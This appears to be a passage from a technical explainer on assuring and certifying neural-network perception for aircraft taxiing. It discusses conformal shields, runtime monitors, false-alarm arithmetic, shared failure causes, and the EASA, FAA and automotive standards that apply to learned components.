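A shield lets the controller keep choosing actions, but only from a permitted set. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* applies one to the version of the taxiing task with five position ranges and three heading ranges. For each of the 15 states, a program calculates how likely the aircraft is to fail within a few steps after going straight, left or right, assuming the safest choices afterwards. The shield permits an action only if this risk is below a limit $\lambda$.

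The camera network may get the aircraft's state wrong, so conformal prediction turns its estimate into a set of states that should contain the true one, for example 95% of the time. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the set includes both "far left and heading left" and "far right and heading right", the first state requires a right turn and the second a left turn, so the aircraft has no permitted action.

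The researchers trained the network on images from a simulated wheeled robot on a taxiway and calculated outcomes over up to 30 steps. The new shield generally reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, compared with an older shield that relies on the network's single best estimate. With 95% sets, the aircraft seldom got stuck, and in some settings it completed more runs than with the older shield. With 99% or 99.5% sets, it was very likely to get stuck. Part of the reduction in failures therefore came from runs that ended early.

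The paper also proves a limit on the failure probability over $n$ steps, but only for perfect perception and an aircraft that never gets stuck:

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n$$

With the strictest tested limit, $\lambda = 10\%$, the theorem's upper bound on the risk over 30 steps is 96%. The actual risk may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't prove that. Keeping the bound at 1% would require a $\lambda$ of about 0.03%. In the model, wind or actuator errors replace one command in ten with a different one, so such a strict limit could leave few permitted actions.

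### Seventy-two false alarms an hour

At 20 frames a second, a monitor checks 72,000 frames an hour. If it wrongly rejects 0.1% of good frames, it raises 72 false alarms an hour, or six during a five-minute taxi. Novelty thresholds can raise many more false alarms. If the thresholds on Dario and colleagues' four image properties each rejected 1% of ordinary frames, together they could reject up to 4%, or 2,880 an hour.

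Dario and colleagues assess monitors by the safety gained, the hazard that remains and the availability lost. Suppose the network is wrong on one frame in 1,000, and the monitor catches 77% of these errors, as the box monitor does, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In an hour it catches 55 wrong frames, misses 17 and rejects 72 good ones. More than half its alarms are false, although it accepts 99.9% of good frames.

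Engineers can filter out brief alarms by requiring three in a row before the aircraft brakes. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a billion, and the aircraft would stop unnecessarily about once in 14,000 hours. But false alarms, like the network's own errors, tend to persist from frame to frame. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 72 false alarms an hour come in about seven groups. Nearly six of these last at least three frames, so the filter prevents only about one unnecessary stop an hour.

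Waiting for two more frames takes 0.1 seconds. For the aircraft parallel to the centreline at 5 m/s, this lowers the switching offset from 23 cm to 2 cm for the 1.5 m limit, but only from 8.73 m to 8.52 m for the 10 m limit. The real delay can be longer because the monitor may miss some of the bad frames. If it catches each bad frame with a probability of 77%, independently of the others, three alarms in a row take 5.2 frames on average, and sometimes many more. The reaction time in the switching condition has to cover nearly all such cases, so the average is too short.

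A monitor can also avoid stops by ignoring harmless errors. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a monitor should ideally intervene only for hazardous misperceptions, since other interventions make the system less available. A perception contract defines which errors are hazardous in each state, but to use the contract, the monitor needs a second source of information about the state.

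### Does a monitor free the network from certification?

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove more about neural networks. Cofer goes further, arguing that the network may still behave unexpectedly but the architecture keeps this from affecting safety. If Cofer is right, most of the evidence can be about the monitor and the fallback controller instead of the network.

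A runtime monitor works best when it does not depend on the network. An independent position sensor, the switching logic and the brakes can then keep the aircraft on the runway with the required reliability even if the network always steers the wrong way. Developers can verify the monitor and the fallback as ordinary software, but they must also show that the sensor's error stays within $\varepsilon_m$ and that the brakes act within the assumed reaction time.

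Monitors that look for signs of error require a more reliable network. If the network makes a dangerous error with probability $q$ and the monitor misses a share $m$ of those errors, the probability of an unprotected failure is $q\,m$. If the monitor misses one error in 1,000, keeping this probability to one in a billion requires a network that makes a dangerous error at most once in a million trials. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the network meets this limit takes about three million independent trials without a dangerous error.

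The value of $m$ also needs evidence. Each trial of a monitor requires a network failure, and the monitor must catch all of 2,995 failures to support a miss rate of one in 1,000. A good network rarely fails, so testers can create artificial faults, as Valentin and colleagues did, but then they have to argue that real faults would be just as easy to detect.

Even a perfect position monitor covers only the requirement it checks, so it doesn't protect against obstacles. It can only stop the aircraft, so it can't make a bad network follow the centreline. Run-time assurance can therefore meet a safety requirement in the network's place, but developers still need evidence that the network steers well enough to be useful.

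### Failures shared by network and monitor

The product $q\,m$ is misleading if the same cause can make both the network and the monitor fail. For example, a dirty lens can cause errors in both TaxiNet and a vision monitor that uses the same camera. If 1% of the network's dangerous errors come from causes that also make the monitor fail, the monitor misses at least 1% of all the network's dangerous errors, however well it detects the rest.

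Cofer's answer is to use different sensors and methods, which helps, but the three estimates in the demonstration are not fully independent. The vision monitor corrects the GPS position, and either of them may initialise the inertial monitor. If the vision monitor tracks the runway's edge line instead of the centreline, it could pass the error on to the other two. Engineers could make the system reject any correction larger than the expected drift. The inertial monitor also can't run alone for long, because an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces an offset error of 2 m after 20 seconds.

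A monitor that uses the same information as the controller can miss errors even when the sensor works correctly. An activation monitor uses only the information the network has extracted from the image. If the trained network does not distinguish a centreline from a skid mark, its activations may look normal while it follows the skid mark.

### Monitors that are themselves learned

An activation monitor gets its thresholds from training images, so a reviewer can't trace a box limit of 1.94 to a requirement, just as they can't trace a network weight to one. Checking whether activations fall inside the box takes only a few comparisons, and engineers can prove that the program performs them correctly. That proof doesn't show that wrong estimates produce activations outside the box. Cofer asks whether developers can always define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

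One option is to give learned monitors a limited role. In the taxiing demonstration, a confidence monitor checks whether the current images resemble the training data, and the system uses the result to decide when to recover from a slow or halt command. If the monitor is wrong, the aircraft may speed up too early, but the other monitors can slow it down again. Dario and colleagues point out that monitors for the operational design domain are mostly explicit rules, which developers can verify and certify. These rules catch fewer kinds of failure than learned monitors, so there is a case for using both and giving safety credit only to the part that engineers can verify.

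Mehmood and colleagues' version of Simplex allows an unproved fallback by checking its output during operation instead of proving it safe in advance. For taxiing, the fallback could propose a complete stopping path each second, and a verified program would check it before the network's next command takes effect. If the new path fails the check, the aircraft follows the last one that passed. In one of their case studies, this design provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands. The check needs the vehicle's state and a model of its motion, so it can't rely on an unverified camera estimate alone.

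### When there is no safe fallback

Stopping is an unusually good fallback because a stationary aircraft can't leave the runway. But a stopped aircraft may block the runway for another that is about to land, which is why Cofer lists avoiding unnecessary stops as a separate goal. An aircraft can't stop in the air. If it is landing, it can climb away and try again, but only with enough speed, fuel and engine power. After a certain point during take-off, an aircraft can no longer stop on the remaining runway.

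In principle, the monitor should switch to the fallback controller before the last safe option disappears. An approach monitor would have to trigger a go-around while the aircraft can still climb, even if the network might recover a second later. Switching this early causes more false alarms, and each go-around has its own risks. If no fallback is safe from some state, the operational design domain must exclude that state, or there must be enough evidence that the network can operate there safely without a fallback.

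A pilot can also serve as the fallback, but a person reacts more slowly than a program. If a pilot who has been watching other traffic needs five seconds to notice an alarm and brake, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s rolls 25 m before it starts to slow down. If the aircraft points 5° away from the centreline and the network holds that heading, it drifts 2.2 m sideways in this time, which exceeds Boeing's limit.

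## What aviation and road-vehicle authorities accept as evidence

Whether a pilot can take over from a learned controller also affects how regulators classify it. On EASA's scale, Level 1 systems support a person's decisions, Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. TaxiNet would be Level 2 if a crew watched it and Level 3 otherwise. This scale is separate from the assurance levels A to E.

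In autumn 2026, EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) were still handling learned components case by case. EASA is writing general rules first and expects applications to follow them. The FAA prefers to learn from real applications and standardise later.

### EASA's proposed rules

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to them. A planned second proposal would apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation.

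The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which lists requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2, including data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules must take these requirements into account. A developer of a taxiing system would therefore meet them mainly through EASA's rules, without a separate approval under the AI Act.

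EASA's concept paper is more advanced but isn't binding. EASA released the proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. It is the first issue to cover Level 3 systems, which would include a TaxiNet operating without a crew.

Until the rules are final, applicants agree on special conditions with EASA for each project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, and none that include items at assurance level A or B. EASA also doesn't lower a network's assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

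### A joint standard that is still a draft

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been developing the standard ED-324/ARP6983 since 2019. Regulators could eventually recognise it for learned components as they recognise DO-178C for software. In autumn 2026, the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the FAA, gave the previous target as June 2026. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments. The working group plans to publish a companion document on use cases in mid-2027, so early applicants may have to interpret the standard without it.

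The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management, but only for networks that are trained by supervised learning and then frozen. Its guidance goes only up to level C, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. It does not cover human factors or information security.

The draft treats a learned component and its data processing as one unit. For TaxiNet, this unit would include the code that crops and shrinks the image, while the steering law could remain ordinary software. Developers would apply a learning process to the unit and existing standards to the software and hardware that run it. They would also have to show that the deployed network still performs like the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this check is possible only after integration, because no single piece of software or hardware contains the whole function.

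EASA worries mainly that the standard will arrive too late to support the new rules. The FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on measuring the deployed network.

### Six characteristics of the deployed network

The FAA's 2024 roadmap gives principles rather than detailed rules. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, applicants should use existing methods unless these are clearly inadequate, begin with low-risk functions and keep networks frozen after deployment. They must also show that AI decisions can be traced to requirements. Because this applies to decisions rather than individual weights, an applicant might satisfy it with an error budget derived from the centreline requirement.

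Where existing methods don't fit, the applicant and the FAA agree on a method of compliance in a document called an issue paper. The FAA has also told industry which six characteristics it wants applicants to turn into requirements and measure. The last column below adds possible evidence for TaxiNet, which does not come from the FAA:

| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence for TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|
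| Precision | Agreement between outputs and the expected outputs in the data | Differences between estimated and labelled offsets |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational design domain (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Estimates on a dry runway and, if the domain excludes snow, on a snowy one |
| Expected error | Statistical measure of error in use | Errors on taxi runs that training did not use |
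| Level of confidence | Statistical assessment of how good an output is | Conformal error limits |
| Sensitivity | Change in output after a small change in input | A proved limit on the effect of brightness changes |
| Data completeness | Coverage of all valid inputs by the data | Images in every bin of the trace table |

"Precision" here means closeness to the label, not the share of alarms or rule matches that are correct. The definition of unintended behaviour is also unusual. If TaxiNet follows a skid mark on a dry runway, it is still inside its domain, so the mistake counts only as an error, not as unintended behaviour. If skid marks are rare in the test images, the mistake will hardly affect the average error, and engineers would need a separate test for skid marks to notice it.

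Data completeness is easier to show for a network that takes a few numbers than for one that takes images. For images, completeness depends on how engineers divide the domain into bins. That is a process decision, and they can't check it by measuring the deployed network. The FAA's objection to the draft standard is therefore more convincing for small numerical networks than for camera-based ones.

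*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on work from 2021 to 2024, evaluates current verification methods and describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### An agreed method for a cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude function is the clearest example of the issue-paper route. The company deliberately chose a simple, low-risk function. The network only recommends an altitude and the pilot decides, so the function falls under level D.

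Collins began with a white paper that contained three kinds of evidence:

- The network's design and intended use, including the operational design domain.
- The training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings.
- Test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the requirements of the advisory function.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the regulations, and recorded the method in an approved issue paper. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the case proves that existing processes can handle a neural network. One of them, Cofer, works for Collins. Their paper gives no error rates or test counts, so outsiders can't judge how rigorous the evidence was.

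The agreement covers the method of compliance but does not approve a product. It also avoids the two hardest problems for TaxiNet, because level D has no objectives for low-level requirements and the older algorithm supplies the expected outputs for tests.

### An airport-sign detector at level D

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, of the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, designed a hypothetical system that finds airport signs in camera images. They considered three uses for the same network. Reading signs aloud to the pilot would be level D. Braking automatically when the crew ignores a "do not enter" sign would be level C. Guiding an aircraft that taxis by itself would be level B or A, depending on the aircraft.

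They developed the first version and compared their work with the 11 development and verification objectives that DO-178C sets at level D:

| Objectives | Number | How the study handled them |
|---|---|---|
| Write high-level requirements and report derived ones for safety assessment | 2 | Written network requirements and the training dataset; no formal safety assessment |
| Check that these are accurate, traceable and consistent with system requirements | 3 | Peer review of the text and the images |
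| Develop a software architecture | 1 | Left out, because the network is a single module |
| Load the code on the target computer and check that it is compatible | 2 | Left out as conventional work |
| Show that the code meets its requirements and is robust | 2 | Tests on a PC with normal and abnormal images |
| Cover all high-level requirements with tests | 1 | Peer review of images sorted by requirement number |

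Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a level D system can meet all the objectives. Their conclusion is plausible, but it depends on counting the training dataset as part of the requirements. Conventional software has to meet every high-level requirement, whereas a network may pass even if it gets some of its training images wrong.

The researchers required the network to detect at least 95% of signs correctly, a threshold they chose arbitrarily. They tested it on 150 simulated images, which were 30% of a 500-image dataset, and about 50 frames from YouTube videos. The network detected more than 99% of the signs in these images. If the roughly 200 test images were independent and the network had made no errors on them, the zero-failure rule would support a failure rate of no more than 1.5%, well within the permitted 5%.

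Dmitriev and colleagues repeatedly examined failures on the test images, corrected the data and trained again, so the images used for the final score had influenced training. They also counted correct detections as a share of all real signs, so false detections in normal images did not lower the score. They acknowledge that they wanted to demonstrate the concept, not to carry out full-scale testing.

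A network that never reports a sign would pass the robustness tests, and this gap would matter at level C. In darkness or poor visibility, the network passes if it detects the sign correctly or reports nothing, and in images without a sign it should report nothing. Missing a sign does little harm when a pilot is reading the signs anyway, but it is dangerous when the system itself should brake at a "do not enter" sign.

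### Two networks for level C

The study's approach lacks the low-level requirements and structural coverage needed from level C upwards. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) propose using two different networks to avoid this problem. If both must agree before the system reports a sign, each network needs to meet only level D for the whole system to meet level C.

The two networks were designed to be as different as possible. One uses a 19-layer backbone and the other a 50-layer one. Different people developed them in different programming languages, with training images from two flight simulators. The requirements also call for different hardware. A monitor compares the sign type and box position from each network, and blocks the output if they disagree.

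The boxes agree if their IoU is at least 0.32. The researchers chose this threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time and did not derive it from a requirement on position. Two boxes of equal size can agree while sharing less than half their area.

The comparison makes false reports rarer but missed signs more common. If each of the two networks independently misses 2% of signs, the monitor blocks the output for about 4% of signs, because at least one network missed them. For the braking system, a missed sign can mean a missed warning. The developers would need a separate limit on missed signs, or the system would have to slow down when the networks disagree.

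Both networks could also miss a sign in the same glare, so the case for level C depends on how well the developers can show that the two rarely make the same mistake.

The researchers also recorded which images traced to which written data requirements. The requirements cover three airports, four kinds of weather and four times of day, plus three ranges each for distance, height and sideways position. 500 images are enough to show every condition, but not all 1,296 combinations.

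### No approved camera system so far

Daedalean's traffic detector, which uses cameras to find other aircraft, has come closest to approval. According to AIN's *AI and Sensors Set Boost Situational Awareness* (2025), Daedalean was working with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne in 2021 on an FAA supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design. By June 2025, the company wanted level C approval for two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025) reports that the FAA and EASA were reviewing them together and had completed two of four audits. The first two audits normally cover planning and development, so the audits of verification and the finished product probably remained.

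Daedalean expected approval by the end of 2025, but in October the US pilots' association AOPA reported that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, later thought a traffic detector might be approved in early 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that a system that warns of runway overruns might be approved first. Neither approval appears to have been publicly announced by autumn 2026.

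Little of Daedalean's evidence is public. In an interview with Vertical, the company described testing the algorithm on a separate verification dataset and then locking it. The company also flew a helicopter around a 70-nautical-mile circuit without satellite navigation, using its camera-based navigation, traffic detection and landing guidance. The flight shows that the functions can work together, but a single flight provides almost no evidence of how often the detector misses an aircraft.

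### Credit for proofs, tests and monitors

Regulators can already accept formal proofs for conventional software under DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C that lets applicants replace some tests with formal analysis if they justify that the method is sound. Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have published an equivalent rule for neural networks, though Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal methods as a means of compliance. Under the FAA's approach, a proof of local robustness could support the sensitivity requirement, but the applicant would have to agree on its value with the FAA in an issue paper. Applicants to either authority should expect questions about rounding errors and how many realistic images the proof covers.

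Statistical evidence is better established. The FAA's expected error and level of confidence are both statistical, and EASA wants performance measured on independent datasets. In objective LM-04, EASA also asks for numerical generalisation bounds. The bounds tested by the MLEAP project were inconclusive for deep networks, so most of the evidence for a camera system has to come from the test set.

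Developers can make this easier by narrowing the domain. Durand and colleagues train their level C runway detector on every runway where it will operate, an approach they call "healthy overfitting". A test on those runways represents operation much better than a test on a random selection of airports. The test still doesn't cover every kind of light and weather, and adding an airport requires collecting more data and probably retraining.

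EASA also expects explanations that let engineers and users understand a network's output well enough for their tasks. Heat maps and rules extracted from a network can help explain its output. The activation rules for TaxiNet might therefore support an application, even though they are too inaccurate to serve as traces. Where engineers can't fully explain a network, EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk.

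Runtime monitors are the most promising of these measures for TaxiNet. An autonomous taxiing function would probably fall under level A or B, as in the airport-sign study, so it would be outside both EASA's initial limit and the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983. But ARP4754, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems, lets developers divide a catastrophic risk between two independent parts, one at level A and the other no lower than level C. Developers could therefore build an independent position monitor and its brakes to level A and the network to level C.

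Pairing a learned controller with a monitor is not yet an accepted route to approval. The applicant would have to prove that the monitor and the network do not share sensors or other causes of failure. The wording of the draft standard's limit may also cause trouble. SAE International and EUROCAE state that applicants cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment leads to an item above level C. A hazard assessment normally rates the whole function before anyone considers a monitor, so applicants need to know whether the limit applies to the function or only to the network.

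### Road vehicles

Car makers face less scrutiny before sale in the United States, where they certify their own vehicles and the road-safety regulator does not approve each design in advance. In the EU, an authority must approve each vehicle type, and the AI Act affects vehicle rules through amendments similar to Article 108. Developers in both places use four documents to organise their evidence. None of them requires a reason for each individual weight:

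| Document | Risk it addresses | Evidence for the learned part |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Correct code, working hardware and an intact weight file |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Systems that work as built but not well enough | Performance in known hazardous situations and a low remaining risk from unknown ones |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors of AI components in vehicles | Safety requirements for the model and its data, test results and monitoring in service |
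| UL 4600 (2020) | Hazards of the autonomous vehicle as a whole | A safety case that covers training data, testing and operation |

Under ISO 26262, a network that misses a pedestrian in fog has no fault if its code and hardware work as designed. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard. It relies heavily on tests in selected driving scenarios, a method the airport-sign researchers plan to borrow for aircraft. Developers also set targets for the remaining risk and can use statistics from simulation and road tests as evidence that they meet them.

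ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest of the four to EASA's learning assurance because it applies to the data, the training and the trained model. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before experts agree on a full standard. UL 4600 leaves the choice of methods to the developer, who must make an argument that the vehicle is safe and support each claim with evidence. The value of a proof, a statistical test or a monitor depends on how much it supports that argument. The working group on ED-324/ARP6983 also drew on UL 4600.

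ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at its two highest integrity levels, but it was written for units with a specification. Monitors can take over part of the safety responsibility, as they do in aircraft, if they are independent enough.

None of the four documents excludes learned components from the most critical functions. A US car maker can therefore sell a car whose camera network helps steer it at motorway speed, on the basis of the company's own safety argument. However, an aircraft maker cannot yet use ED-324/ARP6983 for a level B network that steers at 5 m/s.
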